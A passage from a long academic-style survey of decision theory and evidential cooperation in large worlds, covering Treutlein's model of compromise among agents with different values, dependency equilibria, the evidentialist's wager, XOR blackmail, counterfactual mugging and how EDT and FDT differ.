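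Demski's argument matters more for near-copies than for exact copies. An exact copy matches the agent even when she acts out of character, so her act is evidence about what the copy does however well she knows her own inclinations. A near-copy may share only those inclinations, like a predictor who sees only her mood, so once she knows them, her act may tell her nothing more about the near-copy. But the argument is about what an agent learns over many rounds with feedback, and ECL doesn't provide that feedback. Someone considering ECL would keep her initial estimate of the correlation unless she generalised from what she had learned about agents nearby.

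Garrabrant, who also took part in the exchange, regards EDT as obviously correct for ideal reasoners but thinks that CDT's structure comes closer to giving real agents the right answers, despite the oddities in their beliefs. On this view, the ease of learning conditional probabilities is a weaker reason to favor EDT than it seems, because an imperfect learner may learn misleading ones.

### Whether an agent could learn logical counterfactuals

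Nobody seems to have described a comparable procedure for learning logical counterfactuals. An evidential learner can check its estimate for an act against the reward it gets when it performs that act, but it never observes what would have happened if its algorithm had returned something else. Two FDT agents could assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe and still disagree about which facts logically depend on which, and no amount of data would settle it. Recording how often different programs' outputs agree would only give them more conditional probabilities.

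Oesterheld and colleagues consider an agent that maximises expected utility using a logical inductor's probabilities. They say that this approach fails because counterfactual claims are difficult to make. Randomising would fix it, but they don't think a theory of rationality should require agents to randomise. They also observe that the decision theory literature has no formal account of how to assign the conditional probabilities that Newcomb-like problems require. EDT's advantage is therefore that an agent can sometimes correct these probabilities through experience, even though there is no theory of what they should be at the start.

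The gap remains in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), for which Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built a program that compares whole policies. It chooses the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst case its hypotheses allow. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1, the opaque box holds $10 or nothing, and the predictor reads the program's policy. The program takes one box if the predictor is more than 55% accurate and both if it is less accurate. EDT has the same threshold, because if the predictor's accuracy is a, taking one box has an expected value of 10a dollars and taking both has an expected value of 1 + 10(1 − a) dollars.

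Aryal and colleagues argue that their program takes one box for the right reason, whereas an EDT agent does not model the causal structure accurately. But they gave the program the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, and they write that in this setting "there is nothing to be learned". So the experiment shows that the program can use a known dependence between its policy and a prediction, but doesn't test whether it could discover one.

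In the twin dilemma, an agent who had no idea how her twin's choice was related to hers couldn't make up for this by reasoning about the worst case. She would have to allow for a twin who defects whatever she does. Her worst outcome would be $0 if she cooperated and $1,000 if she defected, so she would defect.

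## Modelling cooperation among many agents with different values

In the donation game, all twenty players have the same two options and want the same kind of thing. The agents in ECL differ in what they value, what they can do and what they believe about one another. Treutlein built the first formal game-theoretic model of this situation. It takes the agents' credences as given, whatever their source. Modellers can use it to calculate which agents would gain from a compromise and by how much.

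### Types, beliefs and additive utilities

Each player in the model is a civilisation in a causally separate part of the universe. A player's type specifies what the civilisation values and what it can do to further each type's values. Players know how many others there are, but each knows only her own type. They share a prior over types. After updating on her own type, a player of type t assigns probability p(t′ | t) to any other player having type t′.

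Treutlein mostly assumes that utilities are additive, so the value of an outcome to a player is the sum of what each civilisation contributes to her values. This suits someone who wants to maximise total happiness, but not someone who cares about average happiness across the universe. Treutlein also assumes that only types matter, so a player cares what type of civilisation does something, but not which civilisation of that type it is.

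Let u(t′→t, a) be the utility that a player of type t′ produces for type t by doing a. If there are N players and each type t′ does α(t′), a player of type t expects

EU(t) = u(t→t, α(t)) + (N − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) × u(t′→t, α(t′)),

where the sum covers all types, including her own. The first term is what she does for her own values, and the second is what everyone else does for them. When N is large, the first term hardly matters.

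### When a compromise benefits a type

Compare a compromise with the default in which every civilisation pursues only its own values. In a large population, the compromise benefits type t if

Σ p(t′ | t) × (gain to t when t′ compromises) ≥ p(t | t) × (loss to t when t compromises),

where the sum now covers only the other types. The loss on the right is not mainly the player's own sacrifice. It comes from all the other civilisations that share her values and that also divert resources away from them.

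In one of Treutlein's examples, each player is equally likely to be either of two types. A cooperative act produces 2 units for each type, while a selfish act produces 3 for the player's own type and nothing for the other. With one other player, a player expects 4 units if everyone cooperates and 4.5 if everyone is selfish. With ten others, she expects 22 and 18. Each other player contributes 2 units to her total if everyone cooperates and 3p on average if everyone is selfish, where p is her credence that another player shares her type. In a very large population, she therefore gains from universal cooperation if p is below 2/3.

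This doesn't yet mean that EDT tells her to join. Her own choice doesn't switch everyone from selfishness to compromise; it only changes what she expects of them. Suppose that her cooperating raises the probability that any given player of the other type cooperates by r, and raises it by s for players of her own type. The expected effect on her values, per player, is

(1 − p) × 2r − p × s.

She should cooperate if r/s is greater than p / (2(1 − p)). At p = 0.5, her choice has to bear on the other type more than half as strongly as on her own. If each type could produce 100 units for the other by giving up 1 unit of its own, as in Oesterheld's story about art and suffering, any ratio above 1/100 would be enough. Nguyen and Aldred call the size of r/s highly contested.

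Treutlein handles doubts about how other agents reason in much the same way. One can split each type into players who reason evidentially and players whose acts are independent of theirs. An evidential player can ignore the second group when comparing her options, because its acts don't vary with her choice. In a large population, she should give types with different values less weight if independent players are more common among them, but the total number of independent players doesn't matter.

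### How the gains shrink

A player who thinks most others share her values has less to gain from trade. To find out how much less, Treutlein considers two equally common types with the same resources. In one version, each type's utility is the square root of the resources spent on its values, and in the other it is the logarithm. The gains below, calculated from Treutlein's formulas, are percentages of what a player would expect if everyone were selfish. The last two columns differ in how many units of resources each player has.

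| Credence that another player has the other type | Square root | Logarithm, 100 units | Logarithm, a billion units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 25% | 5.4% | 17% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 3.3% | 9.4% |

In the square-root case, the gain is roughly proportional to the square of the credence. A player who thinks the other type is rarer expects less help from it, and under the best compromise each type also spends less on the other's values. Each spends half its resources this way when the credence is 50%, a tenth at 25%, and just over 1% at 10%. Stuart Armstrong, who studied acausal trade in a similar model, calls this a "double decrease".

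With logarithmic utility, the first few units spent on someone's values produce most of the utility. A civilisation with a billion units can therefore give away a small share and produce nearly as much utility for the other type as it would by giving everything. The gains then fall roughly in proportion to the credence. So how much ECL matters in practice depends a lot on how quickly returns diminish for the values in question, which is an empirical question under any decision theory.

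### Choosing a compromise

Many compromises would usually benefit everyone, and the players can't discuss which to adopt. Treutlein shows that they get the most out of cooperation only if they all maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions. Otherwise, two players could each do a little more of what they are relatively good at and both be better off. Oesterheld had suggested putting all the utility functions on a common scale and adding them up. Treutlein objects that this may leave some players worse off than without cooperation.

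Treutlein prefers the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximises the product of the agents' gains over what they would get without an agreement. Agents in ECL don't bargain, but this solution is the only one that satisfies a few plausible axioms, so similar agents reasoning separately might all settle on it.

A compromise that benefits everyone can still give some players a reason to break away. In one three-player example, each player gets 3 without cooperation. Two of them can do a lot for the third, who can do little for them. The Nash bargaining solution gives the three players about 4.33, 4.33 and 5.67, but the first two could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other. In another example, a general compromise also benefits everyone, but two players would do better still in a pact that cuts the third's payoff by two-thirds. No outcome then gives the pair as much as their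 pact would while leaving the third as well off as she was without cooperation. Treutlein therefore doubts that the selfish default is the right baseline, but leaves the choice open.

### Spohn's dependency equilibrium

Modelling which compromises rational players could settle on requires an equilibrium concept. Nash equilibrium treats the players' acts as independent, and with additive utilities the only Nash equilibrium is for every type to pursue its own values. Correlated equilibrium allows the acts to be related, but it assumes that deviating gives a player no evidence about what the others are doing. Treutlein rejects both because neither can represent the reasoning behind ECL, which is a further reason to build the model on conditional expected utility.

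Treutlein instead uses Wolfgang Spohn's concept of a dependency equilibrium, a joint probability distribution over the players' acts in which each act played has the highest conditional expected utility. Treutlein interprets the distribution as the players' shared beliefs about what they will all do, since players who randomised in separate universes would do so independently.

Consider a prisoner's dilemma with the following payoffs.

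| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 each | Player 0, other 4 |
| **Player defects** | Player 4, other 0 | 1 each |

Suppose both players are certain that both will cooperate. Defecting then has probability zero, so its conditional expected utility is undefined. Spohn's remedy is to approach this distribution through a sequence of others in which every act has some positive probability. For each whole number n from 3 upwards, let the probability that both defect be 1/n, let each of the two mismatched outcomes have probability 1/n², and let mutual cooperation have the rest. Then

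- value of cooperating = 3 × (1 − 1/n − 2/n²) / (1 − 1/n − 1/n²)
- value of defecting = (4/n² + 1/n) / (1/n + 1/n²) = (n + 4) / (n + 1)

At n = 10, cooperating is worth about 2.97 and defecting 1.27. As n grows, the probability of mutual cooperation approaches 1, the value of cooperating approaches 3, and the value of defecting approaches 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore a dependency equilibrium.

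A player who is uncertain what the other will do should still cooperate if their choices are dependent enough. As before, let p and q be the probabilities that the other player cooperates given that she cooperates and given that she defects. Cooperating is worth 3p and defecting 1 + 3q, so she should cooperate if p − q is above 1/3. Buhler (2022), in *What if Alice is uncertain whether she and Bob are decision-entangled?*, derives this threshold for an agent who is uncertain whether her choice and the other's are linked. It doesn't matter what she expects the other to do if they aren't linked, because these payoffs are additive, with cooperating giving the other player 3 and defecting giving oneself 1. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator were 5 instead of 4, the threshold would lie between 1/3 and 1/2, and she would also need to estimate how often an unlinked opponent cooperates.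 With additive payoffs, an agent in ECL therefore doesn't need to estimate what the many agents whose choices aren't linked to hers will do.

### Why the concept doesn't select an outcome

The result for mutual cooperation depends on the sequence. If we swap two of the probabilities, so that each mismatch has probability 1/n and mutual defection has probability 1/n², the sequence still tends to certain mutual cooperation. But defecting is now worth (4n + 1)/(n + 1), which tends to 4, so it beats cooperating.

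As in the earlier example of the slipping hand, the result depends on why a player might do something she is almost sure not to do. In the first sequence, a defection most likely comes from the reasoning both players share, and in the second, from her own slip. With these payoffs, a sequence supports mutual cooperation as long as the probability that the other player cooperates, given that she defects, tends to at most 2/3.

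Spohn's definition requires only that some suitable sequence exists, so mutual cooperation counts as an equilibrium for any two players of this game, even two who have nothing in common. But if the second sequence describes their actual beliefs, each would rather defect. To determine whether cooperation is rational for two particular agents, a modeller still has to work out what each should believe if she defects.

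Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium, because every Nash equilibrium is one. Another is the distribution in which mutual cooperation has probability 1/3, mutual defection has probability 1/3, and each of the two mismatched outcomes has probability 1/6. Here p is 2/3 and q is 1/3, so cooperating and defecting both have an expected value of 2.

Larger games have many more dependency equilibria. Spohn proved for two players, and Treutlein for many players with different types, that any combination of definite acts is a dependency equilibrium if everyone likes it at least as much as some Nash equilibrium. Game theorists call such results folk theorems. The proof constructs a sequence in which a player who departs from the compromise expects all the others to play the Nash equilibrium, and so never gains by departing. With additive utilities, every compromise that leaves no type worse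 off than the selfish default is therefore a dependency equilibrium. This includes the Nash bargaining solution, but also a compromise that gives nearly all the gains to a single type.

Some dependency equilibria leave one player worse off than a Nash equilibrium would. In an example of Treutlein's, two players get 3 each in the Nash equilibrium, but one of them can act in a way that leaves the other with −3 at best. If the players bargain from that threat, the compromise gives the threatened player 2.5 and the other 4.75. This is still a dependency equilibrium, since the threatened player may believe that the other will carry out the threat unless she accepts the compromise. Treutlein thinks threats should matter even less in ECL than in ordinary bargaining, but the equilibrium concept doesn't exclude them.

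The evidential formulation lets researchers state precisely what players must believe for a compromise to be rational, but it places almost no limits on what players may believe. Treutlein lists several open problems. One is whether one can rigorously justify an inference such as "if I choose the Nash bargaining solution, other players will probably choose it too". Others are how to do without a common prior, and what happens if there are about as many value systems as civilisations. In that case, a player can no longer assume that her own sacrifice is negligible compared with what others do for her.

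### The evidentialist's wager

Someone who doubts EDT could still use Treutlein's model because of the evidentialist's wager described earlier. The stakes under EDT grow quickly with the number of correlated agents.

Suppose a box holds one dose of a life-saving drug. A second box holds ten doses if a perfect predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and is otherwise empty. Under CDT, taking both boxes saves one more life than taking only the second. Under EDT, taking only the second saves nine more lives than taking both. If the agent weights these differences by her credence in each theory, she should take only the second box when her credence in EDT is above 10%.

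Now suppose that a million other agents far away face the same choice, that their choices match hers, and that she cares about all the patients. Under CDT her choice still makes a difference of one life, because she can't affect the other agents. Under EDT it makes a difference of about nine million, so a credence in EDT of about one in nine million is enough. In a large universe, far more than a million agents could be correlated with her.

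The wager assumes that the stakes under the two theories can be compared on a common scale, and that one should act on such comparisons even when the credence is tiny. Many people reject the second assumption in other contexts, such as when a stranger promises an astronomical reward for a small payment. The argument seems much stronger for someone with a 20% credence in EDT than for someone who has merely failed to rule it out. It also assumes the relevant correlations. If an agent's choice is evidence only about people who share her values, the stakes under EDT may be enormous and still count against cooperating with anyone else.

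One could apply the same argument to EDT and FDT. If only the choices of exact copies depend on one's own under FDT, then more agents' choices do so under EDT, and an agent unsure between the two theories would mostly follow EDT. But if many agents share an exact calculation and already know roughly what its result will be, their choices provide little evidence about one another, so more is at stake under FDT. The wager favours whichever theory implies more dependence in a given case, so it doesn't consistently support EDT over FDT.

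### Agents who disagree about the correlation

All the players in the model share one distribution over what everyone will do. Treutlein concedes that this assumption is too strong unless something forces the players to agree, such as repeated interaction or mutual simulation. A stronger objection is that these correlations are relative to each agent's beliefs, so two agents might both reason well and still disagree about whether their choices are correlated.

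Suppose that Alice and Bob can read each other's source code but can't work out in advance what it returns. Each predicts what programs will do using rules of thumb that have worked well in the past. They can check these rules whenever a program runs, so they should come to agree about what programs actually do. But they can test a belief about how Bob would respond to a certain commitment from Alice only if she makes it. Suppose her rules lead her to expect a bad response, so she doesn't commit, while Bob's rules lead him to believe that he would have responded well. They miss out on cooperating and get no evidence that would settle their disagreement, and it isn't clear that either of them is mistaken.

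In the prisoner's dilemma above, Alice might think that p − q is 0.5 while Bob thinks it is 0.2. She cooperates and gets 0, while he defects and gets 4. If they later found out what had happened, Alice might revise her estimate, but in ECL they never find out.

Even where agents can communicate, this may not solve the problem, because Bob has to use the same disputed rules to decide what Alice's announcement shows about her program. Agents that occasionally tried an act at random could discover that cooperation works, but random acts can also disrupt existing cooperation. The researcher who raised this objection is still mildly optimistic that very capable agents would converge on similar rules, and estimates a chance of about 20% that superintelligences whose only aim was to coordinate would fail for this reason.

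The objection weakens one of the better arguments for the evidential formulation, which is that there are accepted standards for criticising credences. Evidence constrains an agent's credences about what happens, but it constrains her credences conditional on acts she never performs much less. Many different values for those conditional credences are consistent with everything she has observed.

FDT would avoid the problem if there were a fact about which outputs logically depend on which, and if capable agents could discover it. At least one of Alice and Bob would then be wrong, and more thought might show which. But jessicata (2026), in *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, denies that there are such facts, and argues that defining logical counterfactuals is a philosophical as well as a technical problem, and ultimately not a well-posed one. If so, two FDT agents with different graphs are in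 the same position as Alice and Bob. Even if jessicata is wrong, nobody has a method for finding the right graph, so FDT agents currently have no better way to reach agreement.

### Whether agents correlate mainly with those who share their values

DiGiovanni objects that agents may correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. In that case, r/s in the formula above is small, and cooperating is mostly evidence that one's allies are giving resources away. These doubts mainly concern humans and early AI systems but probably extend to advanced superintelligences.

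Buhler argues in detail for a similar view in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023), which he now considers superseded by an earlier essay of DiGiovanni's that makes the same case. Buhler accepts that people should in theory engage in ECL, but he thinks that agreeing on a decision theory is far from enough to link two agents' choices. The agents must also process information in similar ways and have seen compatible evidence, or they will reach different conclusions about whether they are linked.

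Buhler argues that two agents who meet these conditions most likely do so because they have a common origin, such as shared genes, experiences or architecture. He compares this to biology, where animals that look and behave exactly alike are usually related, although unrelated species sometimes evolve similar features. A common origin also shapes what agents value. The choice of a woman who has just had lunch is more likely to match her own choice before lunch than that of a random believer in ECL from another galaxy. Buhler thinks even her choices before and after lunch might not match, since small differences in her mood or in how she heard an argument could change her mind.

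Someone might reply that an agent should cooperate with the few counterparts who will have different values anyway. Buhler answers that these few wouldn't be a representative sample of the universe's cooperators, because each of them reached her way of thinking by some unusual route. She can't predict what they value without simulations that would take more resources than the trade is worth. Nguyen and Aldred partly answer this by suggesting that we make AI systems cooperative towards other value systems in general, which has a good chance of benefiting many kinds of agents even if we can't tell who they are.

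The common-origin argument seems plausible for the details of how people think, but less so for short and abstract reasoning. Two civilisations with no shared history can both discover that 7 is prime, and perhaps both can work through the donation game. The objection also works only if r is smaller than s by a large enough factor. If returns diminish quickly enough for each type to do a hundred times as much good for the other as it gives up, an agent with p = 0.5 should cooperate unless her choice bears on her allies more than a hundred times as strongly as on agents of the other type. Buhler's point about unpredictable values makes such large gains less likely, because an agent who doesn't know what others want can rarely help them that much.

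FDT does not easily solve this problem. On a strict reading, two agents with different values evaluate the decision function on different inputs, so changing the output for one leaves the other's unchanged. An agent's choice would then be linked only to the choices of agents who share her values, which is worse for ECL than anything DiGiovanni suggests. A proponent could instead say that both agents run a common subroutine that doesn't mention any particular agent's values, such as "adopt the fairest compromise". If they do, an FDT agent can treat the two choices as fully dependent, whatever each agent values. But Buhler doubts that distant agents run such a subroutine, and one would have to estimate how many do.

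### Asymmetric games

Even agents who agree about their correlation may have different options, so it is unclear what doing the same thing would mean for them. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden deals with this by defining actions broadly. Deciding to be more inclined to help other value systems counts as an action, and so does using a particular algorithm to decide. Two agents in very different circumstances can both do either of these. Finnveden then looks for a joint policy that each party expects to benefit from, given how much it thinks its own choice influences the other's.

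A small example shows why this is useful. Alice and Bob can each give the other 5 units at a cost of 1. Alice thinks that her joining makes Bob 50 percentage points more likely to join, but Bob thinks that his joining makes Alice only 10 points more likely to. On equal terms, Alice expects to gain 2.5 for a cost of 1, while Bob expects to gain 0.5 for the same cost and refuses. If Alice instead gives 2.25 times as much, Bob expects to gain 1.125 for his cost of 1, and Alice still expects to gain 2.5 for a cost of 2.25. More generally, if they can scale their contributions freely, there is a deal that suits both whenever

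r(A) × r(B) × b(A) × b(B) > c(A) × c(B),

where r is each agent's estimate of her or his influence on the other, b the benefit each can provide and c its cost. So the two don't have to agree about the correlation to cooperate. But each has to know roughly what the other believes in order to work out the terms, which is hard for agents who can't communicate.

loops (2026), in *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma*, gives a functional treatment of an asymmetric game. A thousand identical agents can each pay $1 to volunteer. If anyone volunteers, everyone who didn't gets $1 million, while volunteers get nothing. The agents can't randomise. If they all have the same information, they all do the same thing, so the best they can do is not to volunteer.

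If each agent now has a different serial number from 1 to 1,000, followers of CDT and EDT still don't volunteer. An agent who knows she is number 7 loses $1 by volunteering, whatever the others do. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that chooses a policy, a rule assigning an act to each possible observation. A follower of this version picks the best policy before taking her number into account. The best policies have exactly one agent volunteer, and they are all equally good. The agents run the same procedure, so they break the tie the same way. One agent pays $1 and the other 999 get $1 million each.

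The agents must all break the tie in the same way, so near-copies could easily end up with no volunteer or with several. A commenter on the post doubts that a good decision theory should pick an arbitrary winner rather than toss a coin. If the agents could randomise independently, they would lose little by doing so. At the best probability of volunteering, about 0.7%, roughly seven agents would volunteer on average, and the average payoff would be about $992,000 per agent, compared with $999,000 for the perfect tie-break. Near-copies could do this too, since small differences in their probabilities would hardly matter.

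FDT succeeds here because it evaluates whole policies, not because of its counterfactuals. An evidential agent who evaluated policies before taking her number into account would reach the same result, since she would reason that if she adopts the policy "number 1 volunteers", her identical counterparts adopt it too. The FAQ *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* suggests that evaluating policies in this way arguably makes interactions more symmetric in general, because agents who set aside what distinguishes them face more similar problems.

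## Deciding which information to set aside before choosing

In the volunteer's dilemma, agents with serial numbers do best if they choose a policy before taking their own numbers into account. Knowledge about the other players can hinder cooperation even more. An evidential agent cooperates because her choice is evidence about what others do, and she loses this reason once she has better evidence of what they do.

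### The devious postal worker

Oesterheld imagines a donation game in which twenty players reply by postcard. One player writes a C on her card and takes it to the post office, where the staff have read such cards for years and can predict the replies almost perfectly. A clerk tells her that 18 of the other 19 players will defect and one will cooperate. He hands back the card in case she wants to change it.

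Before this, she might have expected many more cooperators if she cooperated than if she defected. Now she expects about one either way, so cooperating is worth $2 and defecting $7, and EDT recommends defecting. In Oesterheld's notation, she has no evidential reason to cooperate if

E[other cooperators | she cooperates, prediction] ≈ E[other cooperators | she defects, prediction].

A cheerful prediction wouldn't help, because defecting pays $5 more whatever the others do.

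The postal workers tell every player what the others will do. This gives all the players the same reason to defect, which is why the workers predict so little cooperation. Nearly everyone gets $7, though each would have received $38 if they had all cooperated. A player would benefit from being the only one to hear a prediction, but when everyone hears one, they all end up worse off.

Oesterheld's solution is for the player to commit, before going to the post office, to cooperating whatever the clerk says. If similar players are likely to do the same, her commitment is evidence that the clerk will have better news. She could follow a general rule of doing whatever she would have committed to before she learned what she now knows, instead of making a separate commitment for each odd situation. A decision theory that includes this rule is called updateless.

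An updating follower of EDT who has observed o does the act a with the highest value of

Σ Cr(w | a, o) × U(w).

An updateless follower of EDT goes back to the credences Cr₀ that she had at some earlier standpoint. She finds the policy π with the highest value of

Σ Cr₀(w | π) × U(w)

and then does whatever π prescribes for o. She still responds to what she learns. If she bites into an apple and it tastes foul, she throws it away, as she would have planned to do with a foul apple.

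Updating and updateless agents behave differently in a problem called counterfactual mugging. A trustworthy predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicts she would have paid the $100 after tails. The coin lands tails. An updating agent keeps her money because she knows she will get nothing in return. An updateless agent pays because, before the toss, the policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

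### Paying not to know

An evidential agent who updates on what she sees and can't commit to a choice in advance may pay to avoid information. Isaacs and Levinstein's *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024) describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the experimenters will show the agent what is in the opaque box unless she pays them $1. She knows that if she sees the contents, she will take both boxes, whether the opaque one is full or empty. The predictor will have foreseen this and probably left it empty. If she doesn't look, she will take only the opaque box and probably find $1,000,000. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, her expected payoff is $989,999 if she pays and $11,000 if she looks, so she pays.

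Since she can't commit herself, this is a reasonable purchase. It stops her from later making a choice she now thinks is bad. Players in the postal game would have a similar reason to pay the clerk to keep quiet if they expected the other players to pay too.

Isaacs and Levinstein think another case is much worse for EDT. John's captors toss a fair coin in private and will torture him if it lands tails. They first put him through two rounds in which a light flashes either red or green. Each flash has a 90% chance of being red if the coin landed tails and a 10% chance if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later flash is also red. His captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees red. One of the two flashes is bright and the other dim, in random order.

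Suppose John sees a dim red flash. If he is someone who doesn't pay, there is a 0.45 probability that the coin landed tails and he sees the flash, and a 0.05 probability that it landed heads and he sees it. His chance of torture is then 0.45/0.5, or 90%. If he is someone who pays, he sometimes sees red only because he rigged the light. This adds 0.0225 to both probabilities, so his chance of torture is 0.4725/0.545, or about 86.7%. Under EDT, he should therefore pay, as long as he minds torture much more than losing a dollar or two.

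The coin has already landed, and people who pay are tortured exactly as often as people who don't. John is only making red flashes more common, so each one is less alarming. The philosopher David Lewis complained that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", and Isaacs and Levinstein think this case proves him right. They add that a twin who makes the same choices as John can replace the memory loss. The case then uses the same correlation that leads followers of EDT to cooperate with their twins.

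Under both FDT and CDT, John should not pay. Isaacs and Levinstein explain that John cannot influence the coin under either theory, so his choice does not change its probability.

But Isaacs and Levinstein's objection is aimed at an evidential agent who updates on the flash. An updateless one would compare the policies of paying and not paying from before the first round. The chance of torture is 50% under both, so he wouldn't pay. The objection is therefore to combining conditional probabilities with updating, and an evidential agent can answer it by not updating.

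### XOR blackmail

The same answer works for XOR blackmail, probably the best-known case of this kind. In logic, XOR means "one or the other but not both". Isaacs and Levinstein credit the case to a 2015 paper by Soares and Benja Fallenstein, and believe it too supports Lewis's complaint.

A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has $1,000,000 of termite damage. An honest predictor finds out whether this is true and predicts what she would do if she received a certain letter from him. He sends the letter only if exactly one of the following holds:

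- The house is sound, and she will pay him $1,000.
- The house has the damage, and she will not pay him.

She receives the letter, which explains all this. If she pays, the house must be sound, so she loses only $1,000. If she refuses, the house must be damaged, so she loses $1,000,000. A follower of EDT who updates on the letter therefore pays. The predictor doesn't have to be perfect for her to pay. If he is right 90% of the time and the damage was 10% likely beforehand, her expected loss is about $13,200 if she pays and $500,000 if she refuses.

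But her payment does nothing to the termites. With a perfect predictor, the two policies have these results:

| | House sound | House damaged |
|---|---|---|
| **Pay if the letter comes** | Letter comes, she loses $1,000 | No letter, she loses $1,000,000 |
| **Refuse if the letter comes** | No letter, she loses nothing | Letter comes, she loses $1,000,000 |

Let e be the probability of damage before any letter arrives. The expected loss is

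- for the payer: $1,000,000e + $1,000(1 − e)
- for the refuser: $1,000,000e

The payer loses an extra $1,000(1 − e), so updateless EDT recommends refusing.

Some defenders of EDT think the homeowner should pay. They correctly note that only two of the four outcomes are still possible once the letter has arrived, and argue that she should prefer the one in which the house is sound. But being a payer affects only how often the letter comes and what it costs, not how many houses are damaged. Suppose 1,000 homeowners would pay and 1,000 would refuse, with e at 10%. Each group has 100 damaged houses. The payers receive 900 letters and hand over $900,000, while the refusers receive 100 letters and hand over nothing.

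FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares define it also refuses. Its formula leaves out what the agent has observed, and the damage doesn't depend on her algorithm. A participant in *Let's Discuss Functional Decision Theory* makes a similar point about ordinary blackmail, where the blackmailer threatens only if he expects it to work. FDT agents refuse because of what refusing achieves in worlds where nobody blackmails them, even though they have observed that they aren't in one. The participant once attributed much of this to choosing policies instead of acts, but came to think that not updating on observations was responsible.

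### Three distinctions between decision theories

EDT and FDT can therefore disagree for reasons that have nothing to do with how agents' choices depend on one another. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Carlsmith says he had been treating FDT as an updateless version of CDT. Garrabrant replies that decision theories differ in three independent ways:

- **Conditionals or counterfactuals.** An agent can ask what to expect given that she chooses an option, or what would happen if she chose it.
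- **Updating or updateless.** She can use everything she has observed, or evaluate her options from a prior standpoint.
- **Physical object or algorithm.** She can think of herself as one body in one place, or as an algorithm that may be running in many places.

Garrabrant sees FDT mainly as an argument for identifying with one's algorithm, an idea he thinks most decision theorists haven't really considered. Demski says nearly everyone who has thought much about this agrees that an agent controls the policy of other agents sufficiently similar to it, while the other two questions remain open.

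Demski would also split the last distinction into three positions. An agent can reason as if she controlled only this instance of herself, all of her instances, or her whole policy. An agent who reasons as if she controlled all her instances takes one box in Newcomb's problem, but may be confused if both boxes are transparent. In that version, the predictor responds to what she would do if she saw a full box, so she also has to think about her policy.

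Only the distinction between conditionals and counterfactuals concerns the kind of dependence that acausal cooperation requires. The distinction doesn't matter for perfect twins, but it does for Kollin's near-copies, where both variants are updateless and only the evidential one can cooperate. In XOR blackmail and the torture case, an evidential agent can reach FDT's verdict by ceasing to update, without using counterfactuals. Garrabrant thinks it is hard to construct formal examples in which evidential and causal theories differ once both are updateless. Demski gives Troll Bridge as an example of a real difference.

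Rob Bensinger, who posted the exchange and worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says the 2017 paper was meant to leave this question open. As he understands its intent, FDT requires agents to identify with their algorithm and be updateless, but is "agnostic about counterfactuals-vs-conditionals". The institute's researchers used counterfactuals because they thought these would be easier to explain to philosophers. Bensinger believes the paper did not make clear that they also wanted to allow versions of FDT that use conditionals.

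Soares gives a similar account in a comment that Bensinger quotes. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory in 2009, did not endorse FDT's focus on using causal graphs for counterpossible reasoning, which is reasoning about impossible suppositions. Dai hoped that such reasoning could be done correctly by ordinary conditioning on a probability distribution that represents uncertainty about logical facts. Soares recalls that this was one reason Dai declined to be a co-author. Soares disagreed with Dai but tried to make the paper's formalism general enough to include Dai's approach, though he admitted that the paper did not emphasize it.

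A researcher who models ECL with conditional probabilities isn't necessarily rejecting FDT. If she is also updateless and identifies with her algorithm, she holds a version of FDT as Bensinger describes it. Kollin titled a later post *FDT is not directly comparable to CDT and EDT*. A direct comparison is difficult because standard EDT and FDT differ on more than one of Garrabrant's distinctions, so a difference in their advice doesn't by itself show which distinction is responsible.

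These researchers don't entirely agree on what counts as FDT. Demski says that FDT may or may not be updateless, and counts Yudkowsky's older timeless decision theory, which refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, as roughly the version that updates. Bensinger doesn't think the term "FDT" was meant to cover timeless decision theory.

### Four ways to treat what one has observed

*Operationalizing FDT* uses a problem called Parfit's hitchhiker to examine an approach in which an agent sets aside only some of what she has observed. A driver finds a traveller dying in the desert and will take her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him once they arrive. Being rescued is worth 1,000 units to her, and paying costs 1. She is now in town, and the driver can't force her to pay.

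In an ordinary causal graph, everything downstream of an act is in the future, so the agent can't have observed it yet. In Hebbar's logical graph, the traveller's arrival in town is downstream of her algorithm's output, because the driver predicted that output. She has observed something that depends on the choice she is still making. Hebbar asks whether she should forget such facts before evaluating her options, and whether she should cut the arrows leading into her choice. These two yes-or-no questions give four possible procedures, which have the following results in the hitchhiker problem and XOR blackmail.

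| | Keeps observed facts downstream of her choice | Forgets them |
|---|---|---|
| **Cuts the arrows into her choice, then conditions on it** | Doesn't pay the driver; pays the blackmailer | Pays the driver; refuses the blackmailer |
| **Only conditions on her choice** | Doesn't pay the driver; pays the blackmailer (standard EDT) | Pays the driver; refuses the blackmailer |

In both problems, the result depends on whether she forgets, and cutting the arrows makes no difference. An agent who cuts the arrows could still pay the blackmailer, because the letter's arrival depends on both her algorithm's output and the damage. If she sets the output to "pay" and still takes the letter as given, it follows that the house is sound. She could avoid this by fixing her credence in the damage before she varies the output, which is how Isaacs and Levinstein formulate FDT.

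Hebbar uses a stranger case to separate the two procedures that involve forgetting. Early in life, an agent finds a proof that exactly one of two things will happen: she will die soon, or she will set fire to $10. Burning the money isn't upstream of her death, even in the logical graph. She keeps her $10 if she forgets and cuts the arrows, but burns it if she only forgets and conditions. Hebbar doubts that this situation could arise, because it is hard to see how an agent who doesn't update on observations could deduce this unless burning the money really did affect her death. If the situation could arise, it might count against the procedure without cutting, which Hebbar considers more promising for ECL.

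Forgetting only what is downstream of one's choice doesn't always replace a full updateless theory. In a version of counterfactual mugging that uses an unknown mathematical fact instead of a coin, Hebbar's agent refuses to pay unless she is also updateless about mathematics.

### Updatelessness as a commitment
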